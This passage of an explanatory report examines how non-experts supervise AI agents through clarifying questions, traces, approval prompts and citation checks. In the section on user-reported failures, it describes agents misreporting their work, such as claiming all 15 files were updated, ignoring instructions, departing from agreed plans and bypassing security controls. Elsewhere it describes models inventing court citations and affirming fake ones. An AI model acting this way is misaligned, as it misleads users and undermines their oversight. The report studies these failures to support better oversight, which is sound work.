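The tree scored highest each time, but by very different margins. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's gain from using the tree instead of open conversation, which had scored lower than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the tree raised Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by under 4%. The 54% also depends on the averaging method, and a plain mean of the five branches' scores would put it at about 31%. Open conversation lowered the score for two of the three models, so consulting the user doesn't always help.

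All three models are now well behind the best available. Newer models can probably infer more from a vague request, which would reduce the advantage of asking, but no model can infer facts that only the user knows, such as whether the tenant complained in writing.

Zhou and colleagues also hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and the scores again rose as the questions went on. But the researchers gave this person the requirements, much as they had for the simulated user. The test therefore shows that small questions can draw out an intention that already exists, but not that they help people who have yet to work out what they want.

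Software planning is only partly like legal and financial work. The person who orders a website largely decides what counts as a good one, so a record of their preferences is close to a standard for judging the result. The tenant can decide whether to fight for the flat or negotiate a departure, but the tenant's preferences don't affect whether a defence is valid. The furniture restorer can say how many of the van's journeys were private, but can't make the workbench deductible this year by choosing that option from a list. The method should therefore carry over to questions about aims and facts, but much less to choices that require expertise.

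Zhou and colleagues also warn that accumulated answers can amplify an early misunderstanding. If the tenant says "yes" when asked about giving notice, but is thinking of a phone call, later questions may be based on the assumption that the notice was written. They do not intend the method for safety-critical work that requires expert oversight.

### The cost of asking

The burden that an agent's questions place on users seems to depend less on their number than on whether they are worth asking, though more questions may also produce uninformed answers. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations with an agent and judged the one with more questions to be more tiring overall in only 62.5% of answers. When the number of questions was equal, conversations with questions not worth asking felt more tiring. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions often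 failed to improve results on programming tasks. A model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) sensibly instructs its question-writing model never to ask for data that a tool can retrieve. Under that rule, the tenant wouldn't have to type in a case number that is printed on the summons.

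Uninformed answers are a more serious worry. In one of the real sessions that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, about a tool for monitoring website speed, the agent asked three questions and the person answered two with "recommended". That answer leaves the decision to the agent but makes it look like the user's. "Don't know" would be more useful, because it gives the tenant a list of points to raise at a legal aid clinic. For the same reason, an agent should probably not ask the tenant to choose between defences.

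Answering questions first can also make people less careful when they review the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with a chatbot's help. Half of them answered two questions before seeing each recommendation. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement printed on the same screen. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

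The group that answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% against 61%). By the odds formula for approvals, an acceptance lowered the odds of error by about 32% in that group and 36% in the group that wasn't asked. The questions made people more likely to accept any recommendation but hardly changed how well they told good ones from bad. The experiment planted the same errors in both groups, so it couldn't measure the main benefit of asking questions, which is that the agent should make fewer errors.

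Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with an error in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Similarly, the tenant may read the filing's paragraph about the complaint to the landlord least carefully after answering a question about it.

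## Following and approving the agent's steps

While an agent is running, its user can follow the trace and answer requests for permission. Most products offer some version of the same four features for this. The table shows how they work in Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, with examples of how the tenant might use each.

| What the product shows | What the user is meant to do | Example for the tenant |
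|---|---|---|
| Plan of the steps ahead | Correct it before work begins | Delete a step that emails the landlord |
| Log of each action, with reasons | Notice when the work goes off course | See that the agent found nothing from the state's courts and searched elsewhere |
| Screenshots or a live view | Compare the log with what was on the page | Confirm that the agent opened the decision it cites |
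| Approval prompt | Allow or refuse one action | Refuse to submit the document |

The log can be long. Five agents working together on one trivia question exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

People also seldom watch an agent work from start to finish. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Others kept replying to the AI but supervised little, since a long exchange can consist mostly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

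### Three studies of traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people find errors using Magentic-UI's trace and alternatives to it. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list a cooking site's tuna appetisers, and calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium for four visits in a year. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

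Many of these errors were small and easy to miss. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed it.

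For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *cited summary* explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests, and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Participants judged three finished answers for each display, two wrong and one right, and could still open the full trace.

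| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking of the displays is suggestive at best. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had the easier ones, and people spent the most time with it.

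The third study, with 12 new participants, was a more controlled test. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface that added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the trace. Half the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

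When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one ($g = -0.65$). Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% ($g = 0.18$). But when participants missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 ($g = 0.85$). Both effects are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in time includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12) and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes it (0.01 to 1.88).

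The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy improved only because people rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one. So the new interface didn't help people find more errors, though it may have helped them find errors sooner.

A detection rate of 54% is still much better than most of the rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments. By the odds formula for approvals, an approval lowered the odds of error by half with the old interface and by 54% with the new one, compared with 14% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. This is probably partly because participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves. The tenant can check a case number this way, but not a legal argument.

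All three studies used small samples of technology workers and a single agent. The second study used answers from GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, both of which are now well behind the best models. Newer models should make fewer errors like the estimated ticket price, but the errors that remain may be no easier to see. The researchers also made the new displays by hand, and software that generated them automatically would add its own mistakes.

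### Why a sensible process is reassuring

Participants in the second study often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Comparing the agent's approach with one's own is a natural test, and it sometimes worked. One participant, for example, noticed that the agent had skipped one of the criteria.

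An agent can follow a sensible plan and still give a wrong answer. In the aquarium task, "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four, compare with the annual pass" is the right method even if the agent invents one of the prices. The outline of the process often looks the same in right and wrong outputs, so it does little to help a supervisor tell them apart. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasized process the most, did worst on wrong answers.

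Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. Some participants trusted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. It is especially hard to see what an agent failed to look for. One participant, discussing whether a search was complete, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

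The researchers based the ticks in the new interface on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. They suggest that these ticks might have contributed to the higher confidence.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

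A lay supervisor is less able to judge a process than these participants were. A log in which the agent searches for decisions on unrepaired heating, opens four and drafts an argument will look sensible to the tenant even if a lawyer would have started with a different defence. The list of assumptions seems more promising. If it wrongly includes "the tenant complained to the landlord in writing", the tenant can spot the error at once, but the tenant could not tell whether a tick beside "raises every available defence" was correct.

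### How people answer approval prompts

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, but people can answer without reading the prompt. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

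Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, about an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

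Most of the requests are harmless, and a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

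Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than people are at home. Even so, their detection rate of 13.6% is far below the 59.6% for people who decided case by case in Yan's study, where overreach was common. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to what people face when using a reliable agent.

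Some prompts are also hard to judge even when read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt may show a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, the trader might let the agent copy figures from a bank statement into a spreadsheet, and an hour later let it share the spreadsheet with a supplier. Each request is reasonable alone, but together they give the supplier the trader's account details.

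Past approvals do not reliably show what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. An agent that learned from such approvals to ask less often could wrongly treat a tired user's approval as a sign of trust.

People seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is written in plain language and arrives when the user is already thinking about the task. Some users probably reject a plan because they have changed their mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But the difference suggests that users pay more attention to a few well-timed questions than to hundreds of small ones.

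In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users will see fewer prompts, and the evidence above suggests they will lose little protection. The check looks for risky actions, such as deleting data or sending it outside the user's systems, but it doesn't assess whether the trader can deduct the workbench.

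### Failures that users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what goes wrong in ordinary use. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. This gave 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 kinds. The most common were:

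- running on without making progress (15.4%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%)
- departing from the expected or agreed course (11.5%)
- reporting actions that the agent had not taken (10.3%)

Approving a plan is less useful if the agent then departs from it, and the log is unreliable if the agent misreports what it did. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

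These percentages don't measure how often each failure happens, because people can post only about failures they have noticed and most of the posts concerned programming. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each user read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced each kind, and rated how serious and how noticeable it was. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability). They rated bypassing a security control as both serious and hard to notice.

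This is a correlation between opinions, since nobody measured whether participants would have noticed the failures. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of it. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, so rare failures would tend to be rated more serious and harder to notice.

The survey also suggests that supervisors may not remember every agent failure they have seen. Before reading any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of delegation, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After they read the scenarios, every kind had at least one participant who recognised it from experience.

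### Intending to check

Most people say they would check an AI's work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students at a technical university in Milan each answered seven questions about short videos. After seeing what they believed was an AI's response, they rated their trust in it from 0 to 4, then chose whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

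The students chose to verify in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a more trusting option were about 15 times as high. But even when students gave a trust rating of 3 or 4, they chose to verify or reject 79.3% of the time.

Two other results are less reassuring. The odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22% with each question, although trust itself showed no such trend. Students who could inspect and edit a diagram of the events in the video were also more willing to delegate, but their choices matched their trust no better. The groups were small and uneven, so the diagram result is tentative, but it fits the third Microsoft study, where a more detailed display raised confidence without helping people catch more errors.

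The students were stating an intention, and it is easy to promise to verify a future answer. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording "delegation traces". Unlike an agent's trace, these would show what the supervisor does: how much of a task they hand over, what they inspect and whether they take back control after a problem. Nobody has yet tested the proposal.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

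Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. They say that people who spend their days approving an agent's steps lose track of what it is doing and reason less critically, and that their own skills decline. People who use agents for unfamiliar work may never acquire the skills at all.

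Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions, including approvals, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever summaries are confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce them, making careless approval even more likely.

This position paper reports no experiments, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. The research it cites covers several different effects, including lost skill, reduced vigilance and excessive trust, and some of it is users' own accounts. Anthropic found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits the argument about fatigue, but a decline within one session is not evidence of lost skill.

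Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Claude Code's users, for example, seem to have learned to save their objections for plans.

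The tenant never had legal skills to lose, so only the argument's claim about learning applies to them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should regularly do the work without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's, and take breaks from reviewing. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. An accounting firm could do this with its junior staff, but the furniture restorer would need someone else to plant the errors.

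## Checking citations in court filings

A supervisor checking an agent's finished court filing would naturally start with the citations, which point to earlier decisions that support the argument. An American citation usually gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision is printed, the court and the year. For instance, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the *Federal Reporter*. A non-expert can check whether such a decision exists, but lawyers and lay people keep filing citations to decisions that do not exist.

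### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its training text contains many citations, so it learns their form well. Famous decisions appear often enough for the model to reproduce their names and numbers, but an obscure housing decision may appear once or not at all. When a decision about broken heating would support the tenant's argument, the model can still produce a plausible citation, with ordinary surnames, a court in the right state and a realistic page number. Predicting text does not include checking it against a list of real decisions, so an invented citation looks just like a correct one.

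An agent can reduce the risk by searching a legal database and opening each decision before citing it. But it can still misquote a real decision or attribute a rule to judges who never stated it.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that models invent more when users write in lay terms or repeat popular misconceptions about the law, because the model may accept a mistaken premise and build on it. This conjecture is plausible. For example, a tenant might ask for decisions proving that nobody owes rent for an unheated flat, and such decisions may not exist.

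Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as invented if no such case existed or its number belonged to a case with another name. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and may do better. The later models tested also put more citations in each document, and GPT-4o cited far less well-known cases than GPT-3.5 did, which makes checking slower.

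Small rates per citation add up. If a model invents a share $h$ of its citations, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a filing with $n$ citations contains at least one invention is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the tenant's four citations is invented is about 5% at the lowest rate Liu and colleagues measured and 24% at the GPT-5.1 rate. For a brief with 20 citations, the chances are 22% and 74%. Errors probably cluster in practice, so fewer filings would contain invented citations, but each of those would contain more of them.

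### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,334 cases

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's suit against an airline. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered the passenger's lawyers to pay $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. A lawyer on the case had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT had said yes.

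The judge attached the text of *Varghese* to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, then imported the fake decision in full, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has tracked such cases since April 2025. His database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

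Charlotin's database includes decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It therefore counts errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. It gives no error rate per filing, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many false citations passed unnoticed.

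It also mostly records the errors that are easiest to prove. Of 50 entries dated 2 to 22 April 2026, 39 involved at least one invented decision, and only two involved solely real decisions that the filing had misrepresented. Courts may well miss far more misrepresentations than inventions, because a judge can detect an invented case by searching for it but can mistake the misrepresentation of a real one for a weak argument.

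New cases seem to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the fall, and thinks the total is fairly small, all things considered. But some of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves about 940 cases from before 2026. The database had only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the earlier cases later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

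People who represent themselves in court, called "pro se" litigants in the United States, account for most of the entries. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 (59%) involved pro se litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The share was about the same a year earlier, so the numbers have grown for both groups. In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving self-represented litigants. These shares don't show which group makes more errors per filing. Invented references are also a problem in science, where *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain about 147,000 of them.

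### Lawyers who did not look

The lawyers in the database had the expertise that the tenant lacks. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices responsible were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, and ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them.

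Pfefferkorn did not compare these figures with the share of all filings that small firms produce, so they don't show that small firms make errors more often. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, though not all of them. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised for a motion with invented and misquoted citations after the opposing lawyers noticed them.

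These lawyers were qualified to judge whether a decision supported their argument, but they failed at the much easier first step of checking whether it existed. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and misplaced trust in colleagues, and notes that many lawyers had not understood that the tools could be wrong. The physicians who followed ChatGPT's planted errors were also trained experts, but expertise helps only if the expert checks the output.

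Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check citations. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer used CoCounsel, which Westlaw sells, and filed a brief with two false quotations and an invented secondary source. In April 2026 the appeals court removed the lawyer from the case without pay. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% for research tools that search legal sources before answering. They tested products from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but *Farris* shows that such errors still occur.

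Getting most citations right is no defence either. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer who had filed 23 fake citations pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones.

### Sanctions for lawyers and lay people

Judges tend to be more lenient with lay people. Among the 50 entries from April 2026, some cases with an order to show cause may have ended in a fine later, because such an order requires someone to explain why the court should not punish them.

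| Outcome recorded | Lawyers (19) | Self-represented litigants (31) |
|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 4 | 8 |
| Warning or admonishment | 4 | 15 |
| Order to show cause | 6 | 2 |
| Document struck out, no payment | 0 | 2 |
| Payment | 4 | 2 |
| Removal from the case | 1 | 0 |
| Dismissal of the claim or appeal | 0 | 2 |

Three weeks of decisions is a small sample, and the table does not account for how serious each error was. But Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found the same pattern in New York's state courts, where judges were not imposing big fines on non-lawyers.

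Courts can be patient even with repeated errors. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a Nevada suit, a self-represented plaintiff cited a nonexistent decision, *Graham v. Nyquist*, which appears in an April 2025 court order. A year later the court found four more invented citations in the same dispute and issued a warning.

In *Bartholomew v. Public Utility Commission of Oregon*, the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's request for review because of fabricated citations. For a tenant facing eviction, losing the right to defend the case would be worse than a $5,000 fine.

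The largest American sum in Vaquill's count of cases involving lawyers is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, also in Oregon. After the lawyers learned that their filings cited fake cases, they deleted the citations but left the statements of law that the cases had supposedly established, and the court called this a coverup. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. A tenant who discovers a fake citation after filing should therefore tell the court promptly and withdraw any argument that depended on it.

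Some courts are also adding a duty to check citations to their rules. Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar proposal in Texas, under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch for its citations, quotations and accounts of what courts decided.

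### More people in court without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The increase was concentrated in areas where much of the work is drafting documents, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with little change in areas such as patents.

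Plaintiffs account for nearly all of the surge in self-represented suits. The number of self-represented defendants fell slightly, so the surge does not include tenants facing eviction. Evictions also mostly go through state courts, which hear over 90% of American civil cases and have much worse data. A legal aid lawyer cited in The Decoder's article on the surge estimates that up to half of the low-income tenants facing eviction in New York still come to court without a lawyer, despite a law that promises them a free one.

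Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise. A critic at the National Center for State Courts said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that growing consumer debt might also bring people to court, and that nobody has shown that the extra suits depended on AI. But some filers are clearly using AI to draft complaints, the documents that open a suit. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints from both lawyers and lay people, and it flagged 0.1% of those from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

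The exact percentage is uncertain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. But Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT was in wide use, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the increase.

Results in court have changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the arrival of AI and 63% after it. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. If AI had mainly encouraged hopeless suits, dismissals should have risen more. Because there are now many more cases, the number of settlements per quarter has risen from about 390 to over 900. Some people have probably obtained something they would not have got without AI,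 although the data do not show what the settlements were worth.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-style complaints contained more legal citations (a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words against 4.4), but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). Their plaintiffs also won a smaller share of judgments (6.4% against 8.4%), though only 47 AI-style cases reached a clear judgment, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

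This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because people with weak claims or no experience may be more likely to use it. Cohen-Sasson also did not test whether the citations were real. Still, the comparison gives the tenant no reason to take a large number of citations as a sign of a strong case.

### Which advice lay people follow

Experiments suggest that lay people are willing to act on legal advice from AI. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 people, who read legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. Participants were more willing to act on the model's advice than the lawyers' when they did not know the source, and about equally willing to act on either when they did.

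In the third experiment, participants could tell the two apart only weakly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The model's advice used more complex language, which may have made it sound more expert.

Schneiders and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and none of the participants had a real case at stake. Preferring the model's advice isn't necessarily a mistake if the advice is good. Still, the experiments suggest that tenants can't reliably judge whether to file an answer by whether it sounds like a lawyer wrote it.

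### Checking one citation

A better test is to check the citations one at a time. If the tenant starts with the first of the four decisions, which the agent cites and quotes, there are four things to find out, each harder than the last.

**Does the case exist?** The tenant types the volume and page into CourtListener, a free archive run by a nonprofit organisation, or into Google Scholar, and checks that the name, court and year all match. Searching by number matters because a fake name can come with a real number. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where the book actually contains *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

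The tenant also has to open the decision, because a search for a fake case may turn up a real order in which a judge condemns the fake citation. An empty result is a serious warning but doesn't prove the case is fake, because free archives lack some decisions, especially from the local courts that handle evictions. A law librarian or court clerk can often help. Asking the agent whether the case is real is no substitute for looking it up. In *Mata*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT about a fake case and was told it was real.

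To check that a quotation is exact, the tenant copies a distinctive phrase from the filing and searches for it in the decision. Searching works better than reading the two side by side, because a misquotation may differ by a single word. If the phrase is there, the tenant should read the paragraphs around it to see whose view it expresses. Judges often set out one side's argument before rejecting it, and a dissenting judge's opinion is not the court's ruling.

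**Does the case support the point?** The tenant can partly check this by reading the opening and the conclusion to learn what the dispute was about, who won and why. That is enough to catch a decision from another state, one about a shop lease, or one in which the earlier tenant lost on the same point. The tenant may also find that the earlier tenant, unlike them, had complained in writing and set the rent aside, but only a lawyer can say whether that difference matters.

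A cited decision may no longer be good law, because a higher court has overruled it or the legislature has changed the statute it relied on. Lawyers check with a *citator*, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that undermine it. The main ones, Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, require a subscription, though some public law libraries let visitors use them for free.

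The tenant can use free tools to search later decisions that cite the case for words such as "overruled". If a higher court's decision contains such a word, the tenant has good reason to stop and ask for help, but finding none is only weak evidence that the case is still valid. Even a citator's warning takes some expertise to interpret, because a later court may have rejected one part of the decision but not the part the tenant needs.

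The first two checks alone would have caught most of the errors in the April entries, including those filed by lawyers.

### What automated checkers add

Software can do some of this work. Charlotin offers a reference checker, PelAIkan, which in June 2026 was free for three documents a month. That would be enough to check the tenant's answer.

Liu and colleagues tested how well general-purpose models check citations. They took extracts from real briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 short accounts of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. Their best system, an agent using GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors. It reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, along with 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Some failures occurred because the agent,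 like the tenant, could not get the page numbers or decisions it needed.

The agent also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall, $R$) with the share of flags that are correct (precision, $P$), was 55.0%. Since

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

its precision must have been about 41%, so most of the citations it flagged were fine. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, which implies that the agent wrongly flagged around 40% of the sound ones. In an ordinary filing, with fewer errors to find, an even larger share of the flags would be false.

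Such a checker is still useful. When it passes a citation, the odds that the citation is wrong fall by about 74%, according to the odds formula for approvals. That is a much larger reduction than unaided people achieved in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and newer models probably do better. False alarms are also less of a burden when they are about open or laborious claims. If the checker flags a case as nonexistent or a quotation as altered, the tenant can look up the decision to see whether the checker is right.

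A flag on what the decision means is harder to resolve. Liu and colleagues created many of these errors by changing the account of what a court had decided, so a careful comparison with the text could expose them. That comparison may not be enough for the tenant, because the agent may describe the decision correctly and still be wrong to rely on it in this case. If the tenant can get even half an hour with a legal aid lawyer, they should ask whether the agent is right to rely on the decision, and bring the decision and the dates on which they reported the broken heating.

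## Checking figures and payments in financial work

Comparing a figure with a bank record is the closest equivalent in financial work to looking up a citation. How much this check reveals depends on whether the agent is calculating, advising or moving money. The table shows these differences for the sole trader.

| Task | Example | What a non-expert can verify | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
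| Calculation and reporting | Fill in the tax return | Totals, missing items and matches with bank records | At an audit, perhaps years later, or never |
| Advice | Suggest how to invest savings | Fees, sums and the facts about the trader that the agent used | Often never, because good advice can lose money and bad advice can make it |
| Moving money | Pay the timber supplier | Payee, account number and amount | Within days, on the bank statement, but possibly too late to get the money back |

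### A tax return that reconciles and is still wrong

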